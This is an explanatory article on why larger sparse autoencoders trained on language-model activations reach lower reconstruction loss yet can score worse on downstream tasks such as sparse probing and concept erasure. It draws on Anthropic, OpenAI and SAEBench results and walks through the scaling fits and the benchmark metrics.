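# Why larger sparse autoencoders can do worse on practical tasks while their training loss improves

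## What a sparse autoencoder is trained to do and what its users want from it

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal states of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites each internal state as a weighted sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each entry stands for something a person can recognise, such as a language, a city or a kind of coding error. Interpretability researchers, who study how neural networks work inside, use the entries to detect concepts, change a model's behaviour and remove information from it.

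Anyone who trains an SAE has to choose how many entries its dictionary holds. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) reports that larger SAEs, which have more entries, reach lower training loss, but "their performance on downstream tasks often deteriorates". The paper contrasts this with ordinary deep learning, where a bigger model improves in both training loss and abilities. Its evidence for the decline is a set of tests described in *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025). Bussmann and colleagues list probing, steering and circuit tracing among the uses that suffer, but their main experiments test probing and concept erasure, not steering.

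### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes an activation for each token, which is a list of numbers. We can picture an activation with $d$ numbers as an arrow in $d$-dimensional space.

Most of the numbers in the list, called "neurons", respond to more than one thing. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a single neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

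SAE research rests on two hypotheses about how a language model represents concepts, which Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) summarise in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Anthropic's study of its model Claude 3 Sonnet. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a model represents a concept as a direction in activation space, which can involve many neurons. The superposition hypothesis adds that the model uses more of these directions than it has dimensions. A space of $d$ dimensions can contain only $d$ directions at exact right angles to one another, but it can contain many more that are almost at right angles. The small overlaps between these directions cause little interference as long as few concepts are present at a time. A feature is a property that the language model represents in this way.

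If both hypotheses hold, finding the features means working backwards from $d$ numbers to the strengths of far more than $d$ features. In general that problem has no single answer. It is tractable only because few features are active on any one token. Even then, as Bricken and colleagues point out, the exact version is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient method that always works. An SAE gives an approximate solution that takes relatively little computation. Bricken and colleagues chose it over stronger classical methods partly because it can handle billions of training examples, and partly because they worried that a stronger method might recover features that the language model itself can't access.

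### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

An SAE has one hidden layer. The encoder maps an activation $x$ to the hidden layer, and the decoder maps the hidden layer back to an approximation $\hat{x}$ of the same activation:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each hidden unit is a latent, and the number of latents, $m$, is the dictionary size (or width). The matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ has one row per latent, and each row is a pattern that the encoder compares with $x$. The offsets $b_{\text{enc}}$ set how close the match must be for a latent to activate. The function $\sigma$ turns negative values into zero, so $f(x)$ is a list of $m$ nonnegative numbers, most of them zero. Column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that latent $i$ adds to the reconstruction, in proportion to its activation $f_i(x)$, and $b_{\text{dec}}$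 is a constant that the decoder adds to every reconstruction. Because the encoder determines when a latent fires and the decoder determines what it adds, a latent's encoder row and decoder column can correspond to different concepts.

The dictionary usually has many more latents than the activation has dimensions. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on a layer with 512 neurons, and Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of up to about 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet.

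In the standard form, training minimises this loss, averaged over many activations:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|f(x)\|_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction loss, the squared error between the original activation and the SAE's version of it. The second is the sparsity penalty, the sum of all the latents' activations multiplied by a constant $\lambda$. Without the penalty, an SAE with many latents could reconstruct every activation very well by spreading it over thousands of them, but the code would be no easier to read than the neurons were.

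As it stands, the formula lets an SAE cut the penalty in half without changing the reconstruction, by halving every latent's activation and doubling every decoder column. Templeton and colleagues prevent this by multiplying each activation in the penalty by the length of its decoder column. Karvonen and colleagues describe the more common fix, which is to hold the columns at a fixed length.

Researchers usually report sparsity as L0, the average number of latents active on one token, so a lower L0 means a sparser code. All three Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries had an L0 below 300, out of at least a million latents, and their reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

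SAEs differ in how they keep L0 low. The L1 penalty above discourages weak activations but also shrinks strong ones. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) avoids this bias with TopK SAEs, which keep the $k$ largest latents on each token and set the rest to zero. A TopK SAE needs no penalty term, so its main training loss is the reconstruction loss. BatchTopK keeps $k$ latents per token on average across a batch, so one token can use more latents than another. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent and sets the latent to zero when its activation is below that threshold.

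### What "larger" refers to

Several quantities can grow in this kind of work, and the word "scale" gets attached to all of them:

- the number of latents in the dictionary;
- the number of tokens whose activations the SAE sees in training;
- the computation that the training uses, which rises with the number of latents multiplied by the number of training steps;
- the size of the language model under study. Gao and colleagues found that, with the number of active latents held fixed, a larger language model needs a larger dictionary to reach the same error.

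Bussmann and colleagues' claim is about the number of latents, and "larger" and "scale" below refer to that number unless the text says otherwise. Other quantities can change with it. Karvonen and colleagues gave every SAE the same amount of training data, so their dictionaries of 65,000 latents used about sixteen times the computation of those with 4,000. If the larger SAEs do worse, a smaller compute budget can't be the reason. But at the same L0 and the same data, a latent in the larger dictionary fires about one sixteenth as often on average, so it has correspondingly less to learn from. Comparing sizes at equal data is reasonable, but it leaves open how much of a gap more training would close.

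### Two meanings of "downstream"

The word "downstream" causes similar trouble. One common test takes the reconstruction $\hat{x}$, puts it back into the language model in place of $x$, and measures how much worse the model becomes at predicting the next token. The usual summary is the loss recovered:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

Here $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the language model's ordinary prediction loss, $H^*$ is its loss when the reconstruction replaces the activation, and $H_0$ is its loss when zeros replace it. For example, if the ordinary loss is 2, the loss with the reconstruction is 2.5 and the loss with zeros is 12, the SAE recovers 95% of the loss.

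The percentage makes the SAE look better than it is, because wiping out a whole layer's activation does so much damage that almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million latents that recovers 98.2% of the loss on OpenAI's GPT-4, but with the reconstruction in place, GPT-4 predicts text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

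A bigger limitation of the test as a measure of usefulness is that it depends only on $\hat{x}$. Two SAEs with the same reconstruction get the same score, even if one has a latent specific to sentiment and the other spreads sentiment over two hundred latents. Loss recovered measures fidelity better than squared error does, but it does not measure how useful the latents are. Bussmann and colleagues use "downstream" both for this substitution test and for tasks that people do with the latents. The claim that larger SAEs can do worse concerns the tasks, so "downstream task" below refers only to a use of the latents after training.

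### What people do with the latents

Bricken and colleagues write that a good decomposition would, among other things, let people monitor a network for a particular feature and change the network's behaviour in predictable ways by changing a feature's value. Most of the tests in this literature are versions of one of these two tasks.

Probing tests how well an SAE's latents detect a concept, such as whether a customer review is favourable. A researcher runs labelled reviews through the language model and the SAE, then finds the latents whose average activation differs most between favourable and unfavourable reviews. In $k$-sparse probing, the researcher trains a simple classifier on only the top $k$ of these latents. Karvonen and colleagues concentrate on $k = 1$, where a high score means that one latent tracks the concept well, even though the SAE was trained without labels for it.

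Steering means setting the values of chosen latents, or adding to them, while the language model runs. In the best-known example, Templeton and colleagues found a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. When they held it at ten times its highest normal value, the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

Concept erasure means removing a particular concept from a model's internal representations. For example, if every nurse in the training data is a woman, a classifier meant to recognise people's professions may learn to look for "female" and never learn much about nursing. A researcher can try to fix this by setting the latents that carry gender to zero, then check whether the classifier now relies on profession.

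Erasure is harder than steering because setting latents to zero removes a concept completely only if the researcher has found all the latents that carry it. Karvonen and colleagues note that adjusting a few important latents can be enough to steer a model, even if the concept is spread over many others. A dictionary that spreads gender over fifty latents could therefore fail badly at erasure and still steer tolerably well, so a poor erasure score is weak evidence about steering.

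Some of the ways a latent can miss the concept a user wants have established names. In feature splitting, several narrower latents in a larger SAE replace one general latent from a smaller SAE. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) gives the example of "math" splitting into "algebra" and "geometry". The same paper introduced the term feature absorption, in which a general latent stops firing on cases that a more specific latent has taken over. For example, a latent for words that start with S does not fire on "short". Feature composition merges two independent concepts into one latent for their combination, such as "red triangle" in place of "red" and "triangle".

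### What the loss leaves out

The training loss is computed from only the activation, its reconstruction, the latents' activations and a constant. It doesn't measure whether the latents match concepts that users look for, such as sentiment, professions or bridges. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) make a similar point in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies. They write that the objective rewards reconstruction and sparsity, and that recovering a specified structure "is a separate endpoint".

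A language model's training loss measures how well it predicts the next token, which is what people then use the model for. An SAE's training loss mainly measures how well it reconstructs activations, but nobody needs the reconstructions, since the language model already has the originals. Gao and colleagues make this point and conclude that it isn't fair to compare the squared error of dictionaries of different sizes. The larger dictionary has an easier task at the same L0, because choosing 32 active latents out of a million can convey much more information than choosing 32 out of a thousand.

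In an extreme case, an SAE could do as well as possible on its training loss without giving its users what they want. Gao and colleagues and Karvonen and colleagues both consider an SAE with infinitely many latents that uses only one per token. It could assign a separate latent to every possible activation, which would give it perfect reconstruction and an L0 of 1, the best possible values for both. But it would be a lookup table, in which no latent would correspond to anything that two different activations have in common.

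Real dictionaries are far from that limit, and in some studies the loss has been a decent guide. Templeton and colleagues found that dictionaries with low loss, at their chosen penalty, tended to have interpretable latents, though they warned that the loss "is only a proxy". Gao and colleagues report that their own measures of latent quality generally improved with dictionary size. But *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) compares fifteen dictionaries for a model of astronomical images, and the one that steered the model best was worse than average at reconstruction. Bricken and colleagues had earlier looked for a single number that would measure the quality of SAEs as test loss does for other networks, and found nothing satisfactory.

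*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) observes that if two features always occur together in the training data, no objective based on reconstruction alone can reliably tell them apart without further assumptions. More generally, the loss does not use labelled concepts, so a lower loss does not guarantee that any latent better matches a concept a user cares about. The latents may be better or worse, and finding out requires testing the latents directly.

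## How training loss improves with dictionary size

Larger dictionaries reach lower training loss, and the trend is regular enough for researchers to plan large training runs from small ones. Two 2024 studies established this on large commercial language models, one by Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic in May and the other by Gao and colleagues at OpenAI in June. Both groups also examined the latents, and most of their findings favoured larger dictionaries. Later benchmark results, especially those from SAEBench, have complicated the favourable findings about the latents but haven't overturned the loss trend.

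### Error as a function of size and sparsity

Gao and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, and on a series of models that ends with GPT-4. They report normalised error, the reconstruction loss divided by the loss from always guessing the average activation. An error of 1 is no better than that guess, and an error of 0 is a perfect reconstruction.

Some of their runs measure what extra computation buys. Let $C$ be the compute for training the SAE, as a fraction of the compute that OpenAI spent on pretraining GPT-4. The lowest error they could reach with $C$ was approximately

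$$L(C) = 0.09 + 0.056\,C^{-0.084}$$

so each tenfold increase in compute removes about 18% of the error above 0.09. The smallest SAEs did not fit this curve well.

In other runs they trained each SAE until its error had almost stopped falling, which shows the effect of the number of latents $n$ and the number of active latents $k$ without a limit on compute. Their fit for GPT-4 is

$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50 + 0.26 \ln k - 0.017 \ln n - 0.042 \ln k \ln n} + e^{-1.32 - 0.085 \ln k}$$

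For a fixed $k$, this reduces to $A\,n^{-b} + e_0$, a power law in the number of latents plus a floor $e_0$ that a larger dictionary does not lower. The values below come from the fitted equation, not from individual runs.

| Active latents $k$ | Exponent $b$ | Floor $e_0$ | Error with 16,384 latents | Error with 131,072 latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| 128 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.34 |
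| 512 | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.27 |

In every row, increasing the number of latents eightfold lowers the error by about 0.09. The equation holds only while $k$ is small compared with the number of activation dimensions, because reconstruction becomes trivial as $k$ approaches that number.

The largest SAE, with 16 million latents, isn't fully comparable with the others on this second curve, because Gao and colleagues trained it on 40 billion tokens but ran out of compute before it converged. The number of tokens an SAE needed to converge on GPT-4 grew roughly as $n^{0.65}$, so a dictionary ten times as large needs about 4.5 times as much data. At the same $k$, its average latent fires less than half as many times during training. The average latent in a larger SAE therefore has fewer examples to learn from, even when the SAE is fully trained, and Gao and colleagues note that this trend can't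 continue forever.

Curves fitted to the reconstruction error were noticeably better when they included a floor above zero. This surprised the researchers, because a large enough SAE can in principle reconstruct anything. They guess that activations contain a mixture of components, some with little or no structure for a dictionary to learn. When they trained SAEs on 768-dimensional random noise, the error fell with an exponent of only about 0.04, compared with about 0.26 for activations of similar size from GPT-2 small. Larger dictionaries therefore help a little even on noise, which has no features to find. Templeton and colleagues raise another possibility, that some features are continuous families of directions rather than single directions. Later work explores this idea with toy models of scaling.

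### What the error costs the language model

Gao and colleagues fixed L0, varied only the dictionary size, and found a clean power-law relationship between the reconstruction loss and the damage to the language model's next-token predictions. In that setting, a larger dictionary also preserves the model's behaviour better.

Reconstruction error no longer tracks the language model's prediction loss when factors other than dictionary size vary. In the June 2024 version of their paper, Gao and colleagues changed $k$, the number of active latents, after training. When they set $k$ far above its training value, reconstruction became much worse, but the language model's predictions suffered less than the error would suggest. Across the layers of GPT-2 small, there was no clear relationship between the two. Squared error weights mistakes in all directions equally, but the language model relies on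 some directions more than others.

The 16-million-latent SAE recovers 98.2% of the loss but only about 10% of the compute. To get the compute figure, a researcher measures the language model's loss with the reconstruction in place and works out how much pretraining compute would produce a model with that loss. Both scores can be true because language models improve slowly with compute. Suppose the ordinary loss is 2 and replacing the activation with zeros raises it to 12. Recovering 98.2% of the difference leaves a loss of 2.18. If ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 8%, a model trained with a tenth of the compute would also have a loss of about 2.18.

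The compute figure compares the result with other working language models, a more demanding standard than a model with a layer wiped out, but calculating it requires a scaling curve for the language model. The figure does not mean that the SAE found 10% of GPT-4's features, since a minority of features could account for most easy predictions. *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), OpenAI's summary of the work, estimates that a full map of a frontier model may need billions or trillions of latents, and warns that many of the 16 million latents were still hard to interpret.

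### What Anthropic's larger dictionaries contained

Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with 1,048,576, 4,194,304 and 33,554,432 latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. They had first run many smaller experiments to learn how to split a compute budget between latents and training steps. With the best split, the loss fell roughly as a power law in compute. Their loss includes the sparsity penalty, so the curve isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's.

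The best number of latents grew somewhat faster than the best number of training steps. Scaling both this way to minimise the loss therefore leaves less training data per latent.

Many of the extra latents were dead, which Templeton and colleagues defined as not firing on any of 10 million tokens. Dead latents made up 2% of the smallest dictionary, 35% of the middle one and 65% of the largest, which left the largest with about 12 million working latents. The largest dictionary had 32 times as many latents as the smallest, but less than 12 times as many working ones. Gao and colleagues largely solved this problem by starting each encoder row in the same direction as its decoder column and adding a small extra loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct whatever the SAE currently misses. Only 7% of their 16 million latents were dead.

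Some of the working latents in Anthropic's larger dictionaries split a concept that the smaller dictionary already had. For example, one latent for San Francisco in the smallest SAE corresponded to two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. Other latents represented new concepts. The two larger SAEs had a group of latents about earthquakes, and the researchers found nothing related among the nearest latents in the smallest SAE. Both changes can lower the loss, and the loss curve alone does not show how much each contributed.

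To check coverage more systematically, Templeton and colleagues gave Claude a short phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five latents that fired most strongly on the last token. Claude wrote an explanation of each latent, and a person judged whether any explanation specifically named the concept. Coverage rose with dictionary size but was still incomplete in the largest SAE. Claude could list every London borough, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of them.

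Whether a concept had its own latent depended heavily on how common it was. The researchers tested chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 examples in each category. In all three SAEs, a concept had a 50% chance of having its own latent when its frequency in the text was slightly below one divided by the number of working latents. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens would therefore need a dictionary with about a billion working latents to have that chance. A smaller dictionary may still represent a concept that lacks its own latent by combining others, such as "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" for New York City.

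This is good evidence that larger dictionaries contain latents for rarer concepts, which is a reason to want them. But the test only shows that a latent for the concept exists, so a latent for Feynman would pass even if it did not fire on half the sentences about him. Templeton and colleagues report that it was harder to measure how reliably a latent fires on everything that fits its description. They did a basic check for the Golden Gate Bridge latent, which fired strongly on the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, and left the rest to future work.

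### Whether the latents themselves got better

Gao and colleagues made the strongest early case that larger autoencoders also do better on measures other than training loss. Besides the language model's loss, they measured how well single latents match known concepts, how easily a simple rule can explain when a latent fires, and how narrow a latent's effects are. All of these generally improved with more latents, in tests run mostly on GPT-2 small.

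To test for known concepts, they collected 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, including the language of a text, the sentiment of a review and a person's occupation. For each task they trained a one-variable classifier on every latent in turn and kept the best:

$$\min_{i,w,b}\; \mathbb{E}\big[-y\log\sigma(w z_i + b) - (1-y)\log(1-\sigma(w z_i + b))\big]$$

Here $y$ is the correct label, $z_i$ is the value of latent $i$ before TopK sets the smaller ones to zero, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns a number into a probability. The probe loss is the average over tasks, and it fell as the dictionary grew. Raising $k$ also lowered the loss up to a point, but at $k = 512$, close to GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions, the loss rose. On GPT-4, the probe loss of dictionaries with 128,000, 1 million and 16 million latents fell during training, although training never used the labels.

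This test favours large dictionaries in several ways. It takes the best result over all latents, so a larger dictionary gets more attempts at each task. Twenty-one of the 61 tasks concern a set two-word phrase, such as "blood pressure" or "trial court", and a large dictionary is likely to have latents for such narrow concepts. The classifier also uses values from before the TopK step, so it may get useful information from a latent on a token where the finished SAE would have set that latent to zero. The authors say the metric is noisy and depends on strong assumptions about which features are natural.

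The explanations came from Neuron to Graph (N2G), an automatic method that needs little compute. It takes a text on which a latent fires, finds the shortest ending that still makes the latent fire at half strength or more, and checks which words in that ending it can replace with a wildcard. The resulting patterns are the explanation. An explanation's recall is the share of the latent's firings that the patterns predict, and its precision is the share of the patterns' predictions that are right. Latents were generally easier to explain in larger dictionaries with fewer active latents. The exception was a small dictionary of 2,048 latents with $k = 512$, which scored well only because many of its latents fired on so much text that their firings were easy to predict.

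N2G can describe only simple patterns of words, so it favours latents that fire on a few specific phrases. It also measures each latent against an explanation built from that latent's own behaviour. For example, the explanation for the latent that fires on words starting with S, but not on "short", can leave out "short" without lowering its score. Someone who uses that latent to detect every word starting with S will still miss "short". When Gao and colleagues had a language model write and test the explanations instead, on 400 random latents from each SAE, they found it hard to make out any trend.

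"Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" replaced every latent's activation with the value its N2G explanation predicted, then ran GPT-2 small on the resulting reconstruction. Larger and sparser dictionaries did better on this test too. The best of them beat a model that predicts each word from only the previous one, but the replacement lost most of what the SAE had reconstructed.

The last measure concerns effects. The researchers set one latent to zero and recorded the change in the model's score for every possible token, at that position and later ones, in a long list $v$. They then calculated

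$$\left(\frac{\|v\|_1}{\|v\|_2}\right)^2$$

which equals $m$ if $m$ scores change by the same amount and the rest don't change. Divided by the length of the list, it gives the share of scores that the latent effectively influences. For SAE latents this was 10–14%, compared with about 60% for single entries of the original activation. More latents made the effects narrower. So did a larger $k$, until the trend reversed at $k = 512$.

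Narrow effects are useful for changing one thing while leaving everything else alone. They are less useful for erasing a concept, because a concept divided among many narrow latents remains after any one of them is removed.

These differences explain how Gao and colleagues could find improvement where Karvonen and colleagues later found several scores falling as dictionaries grew. SAEBench picks latents by how much their average activation differs between the two classes, rather than trying every latent, and its erasure tests check how much of a concept a small set of latents carries. Training may also contribute, since Gao and colleagues' converged runs used more data for larger dictionaries, while SAEBench gave every size the same amount. The 2024 results remain valid for what they tested, but they no longer support the general conclusion that larger dictionaries have better latents. Gao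 and colleagues had themselves listed as future work finding out which metrics best track usefulness in applications such as steering and anomaly detection.

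## How scores change with dictionary size in benchmark sweeps

SAEBench gives each SAE eight scores, several of them on tasks similar to how people use latents. As dictionaries grow, reconstruction improves and latents become easier to describe, but absorption gets worse, and scores for removing a concept fall for most kinds of SAE. The size and meaning of that drop depend heavily on how many latents the test removes.

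### The SAEs in the sweep

Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 SAEs of seven types: ReLU (the standard form with an L1 penalty), TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Gated, P-anneal and Matryoshka. Gated SAEs compute separately whether a latent fires and how strongly. P-anneal SAEs start training with the L1 penalty and gradually replace it with one closer to a count of active latents. Matryoshka SAEs are trained to reconstruct their input from each of several nested parts of the dictionary.

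Each type came in three sizes, with about 4,000 (4k), 16,000 (16k) and 65,000 (65k) latents. The researchers aimed for six L0 values between 20 and 640, but they could set L0 directly only for the TopK variants. The other types' L0 values differed from the targets by varying amounts, so the suite covers L0 values from about 20 to 1,000. The activations came from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with 26 layers, and layer 8 of Pythia-160M, a much smaller research model. The researchers trained every SAE on the same 500 million tokens in the same order.

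The researchers also scored Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of JumpReLU SAEs, at sizes from 16k to 1 million latents. These SAEs cover three layers of Gemma-2-2B and three of Gemma-2-9B. This comparison is less controlled, but it covers much larger dictionaries and more layers of each model.

Two of the eight scores, loss recovered and automated interpretability, need no labelled concepts. Automated interpretability measures how well a short description predicts when a latent fires. GPT-4o mini reads passages that activate the latent and writes the description. It then sees 14 unlabelled passages, 10 random and 4 chosen because they activate the latent, and uses the description to predict which ones activate it. The score is its accuracy over 1,000 latents that are not dead. Always answering "no" would give an accuracy of about 71%, so even a useless description can get a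 fairly high score.

### Detecting a concept

SAEBench's version of $k$-sparse probing uses 35 yes-or-no tasks from five datasets. The tasks cover people's professions, the category and sentiment of product reviews, the language of a text, the programming language of a file and the topic of a news story. For each task, SAEBench averages each latent's activation over the first 128 tokens of each text. It uses 4,000 texts to choose the top $k$ latents ($k$ = 1, 2 or 5) and train a logistic regression on those latents, then measures the regression's accuracy on 1,000 new texts. For comparison, the same procedure on single entries of the original activation, without an SAE, reaches an accuracy of 0.65.

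The absorption score examines one family of concepts, the first letter of a word. The procedure for the letter S is as follows.

1. Train an ordinary probe on the language model's activations to recognise tokens that start with S. The probe's direction $p$ serves as the true direction for the concept.
2. Find the single latent that best predicts "starts with S". Add a second latent if it raises the classifier's F1 score, a combined measure of precision and recall, by more than 0.03, and continue in the same way. This step allows for feature splitting, so a concept that two latents share doesn't count as absorbed.
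3. Take the test tokens that the probe classifies correctly, and measure how much of the S direction each active latent supplies.

On a token where these main latents supply less of the S direction than the activation contains, and other latents make up some of the difference, the score is

$$\frac{\sum_{i \in \text{other}} a_i\, d_i \cdot p}{\sum_{i \in \text{other}} a_i\, d_i \cdot p + \sum_{i \in \text{main}} a_i\, d_i \cdot p}$$

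where $a_i$ is a latent's activation and $d_i$ its decoder direction. With invented numbers, if the main latents contribute 6 and the others contribute 2, the score is 0.25. If the main latents are silent, it is 1. All other tokens score 0. The final figure is the average over tokens, and SAEBench's charts show one minus this average so that higher is better.

The definition of absorption changed between versions, so figures from the two are not comparable. In the December 2024 beta, Karvonen and colleagues counted a token only if the main latents missed it altogether and another latent supplied at least 40% of the S direction. The final version has no such minimum, so it also includes cases where the main latents fire weakly. But it counts any contribution in the S direction, even from a latent whose direction overlaps with it only slightly.

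### Removing a concept

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (Karvonen, Rager et al., 2024) introduced the two erasure tests in the suite. Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) automates an earlier method called SHIFT, in which a person reviews the latents that influence a classifier and removes the irrelevant ones. SCR has four steps in the example with professors and nurses.

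1. Build a biased training set that contains only male professors and female nurses, and a balanced test set that contains all four combinations of gender and profession.
2. Train a linear classifier on the language model's activations for the biased set. It learns some mixture of gender and profession.
3. Train another classifier to recognise gender, and rank the SAE's latents by their effect on it.
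4. Set the top $n$ latents to zero, and measure how well the biased classifier now identifies professions in the balanced set.

The ranking uses an attribution score for each latent,

$$I = (d \cdot P)\,(\bar{a}_{\text{pos}} - \bar{a}_{\text{neg}})$$

where $d$ is the latent's decoder direction, $P$ is the gender classifier's weight vector, and the bracket is the difference between the latent's average activations on the two genders. A latent ranks high if it moves the classifier strongly and fires more for one gender than the other.

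The SCR score is the share of the possible improvement that the removal achieves:

$$S_{\text{SCR}} = \frac{A_{\text{abl}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{base}}}$$

Here $A_{\text{base}}$ is the biased classifier's accuracy before the latents are removed, $A_{\text{abl}}$ is its accuracy after, and $A_{\text{oracle}}$ is the accuracy of an oracle classifier trained directly on the wanted concept. In an invented example, the biased classifier identifies professions with 65% accuracy, the oracle reaches 95%, and removing 20 latents raises the biased classifier's accuracy to 80%. The score is then (0.80 − 0.65) / (0.95 − 0.65) = 0.5. If removing 20 latents from a larger SAE raises it only to 74%, that SAE scores 0.3.

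On Pythia-70M, an even smaller model, the best removal of gender in the 2024 paper raised accuracy on professor versus nurse from 72% to 91%, while accuracy on gender fell from 77% to 52%, close to chance. On Gemma-2-2B, the biased classifiers relied mostly on profession, so the researchers reversed the test and removed profession, which raised accuracy on gender from 64% to 83%. The balance between the two concepts also depended on the classifier's training settings. With a large batch size, the Gemma classifier learned so little about gender that the test was barely useful for comparing SAEs.

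In SAEBench, SCR covers four pairs of professions and four pairs of product categories. After setting latents to zero, SAEBench adds back the part of the activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct, so that removing the latents is the only change. Any gender information in the unreconstructed part remains. Larger SAEs leave less of the activation unreconstructed, so this step should help them if it has any effect.

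Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) needs no biased dataset. The researchers train one probe for each of several classes, such as accountant, architect and dentist. They find the latents that contribute most to one class, set them to zero, and measure how much accuracy every probe loses. If the latents are specific to the class, its own probe should suffer and the others should not. With $A_j$ for the accuracy of the probe for class $j$, and $A_{i,j}$ for its accuracy after removing the latents chosen for class $i$, the score is

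$$S_{\text{TPP}} = \text{mean}_{i=j}(A_j - A_{i,j}) - \text{mean}_{i \neq j}(A_j - A_{i,j})$$

The 2024 paper, the project's Neuronpedia page and the final SAEBench paper all make a sign error by printing the differences as $A_{i,j} - A_j$. If the targeted probe loses 20 points and the others lose 2, which is a good result, the printed formula gives −0.18. The published scores are positive and higher is better, which is consistent with the formula above.

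### Changing what the model answers

In RAVEL and the unlearning test, researchers change latents while the language model runs and then examine its output. RAVEL tests whether an intervention can change one fact about something without changing others. For example, an intervention might make the model say that Paris is in Japan but still say that people there speak French. The researchers run "Paris" and "Tokyo" through the SAE, train a mask that selects which latents to copy from Tokyo to Paris, and check the model's completions. The score is the average of how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same. The tests cover cities and Nobel Prize winners. A method that learns its own directions for the task, without an SAE, scores 0.87.

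In the unlearning test, researchers try to make the model fail multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology. They pick 10 or 20 latents that fire often on biology text and rarely on Wikipedia articles, then set them to a large negative value whenever they fire. They try 16 combinations of settings and measure accuracy only on questions the model originally got right. They base the score on the lowest biology accuracy among the combinations that keep accuracy above 99% on unrelated subjects such as geography.

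SAEBench's closest measures to steering are RAVEL, which checks short factual completions, and the unlearning test, which checks multiple-choice answers. No test in the suite has the model write freely while a researcher increases a latent's activation, so SAEBench provides no direct evidence on whether larger dictionaries are worse for that kind of steering.

### What happens to each score

Loss recovered and automated interpretability scores generally rise from 4k to 65k latents in every type of SAE that Karvonen and colleagues trained, and they rise consistently up to 1 million latents in Gemma Scope. The interpretability result agrees with Gao and colleagues' finding that simple rules explain latents better in larger dictionaries. A latent that fires only on a narrow topic is easy to describe, and the text it fires on is easy to tell apart from random text.

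Absorption worsens with size in every type, though only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs, and it worsens in Gemma Scope as well.

The SCR results are less uniform. The main charts use 20 removed latents, few enough for a person to check by hand. At a fixed number like this, scores fall as dictionary size grows for most SAE types. Matryoshka SAEs generally improve, and so do ReLU SAEs between 16k and 65k, although they score the lowest of any type. In Gemma Scope, both SCR and TPP get worse at larger sizes.

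Sparse probing scores change little with dictionary size, and the researchers warn that they fall in a narrow range and barely distinguish the SAEs. The direction of the change also depends on the layer. In the beta, Karvonen and colleagues found that larger dictionaries were strictly worse at layer 5 of Gemma-2-2B but gave mixed results at layer 19. They suggest this may have to do with later layers representing more abstract features.

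For unlearning, the layer matters more than dictionary size. At the deepest layer tested in each Gemma model, Gemma Scope SAEs of every size score close to zero.

SAEBench presents most of its width results as charts. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) gives exact scores for two Gemma Scope SAEs, with 16k and 65k latents, from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The table shows the average and standard deviation for each test over five runs with different random seeds.

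| Score | 16k latents | 65k latents |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, $k = 1$ | 0.756 ± 0.004 | 0.722 ± 0.009 |
| Sparse probing, $k = 5$ | 0.871 ± 0.004 | 0.852 ± 0.003 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.820 ± 0.003 | 0.839 ± 0.004 |
| RAVEL | 0.696 ± 0.003 | 0.706 ± 0.001 |

The smaller SAE is better at probing, but the larger one is easier to describe and does slightly better on RAVEL, the test in the suite that comes closest to measuring a targeted edit of the model's output. This is only one pair of SAEs, and Chanin did not try to match their L0 because he was measuring noise rather than the effect of size.

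### Whether larger dictionaries only need a bigger budget

Suppose an SCR test removes 20 latents from each of two SAEs, one with 16k latents and the other with 65k. That is about one latent in 800 for the smaller SAE but one in 3,300 for the larger. The larger SAE might score worse simply because the test changes a smaller fraction of it.

Karvonen and colleagues raised this possibility in the beta. When they removed only a few latents, smaller SAEs were clearly better at low L0, and they called this result "perhaps unsurprising" for that reason. They then took each TopK SAE's best score across budgets of 10, 50, 100 and 500 latents, and saw no clear advantage for wider SAEs.

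In the final paper, Karvonen and colleagues reject the explanation. They compared 16k and 65k SAEs at six budgets from 5 to 500 and report that the decline persists for types without a nested design, except ReLU SAEs, which improved with size. They suspect that feature splitting or absorption causes the decline.

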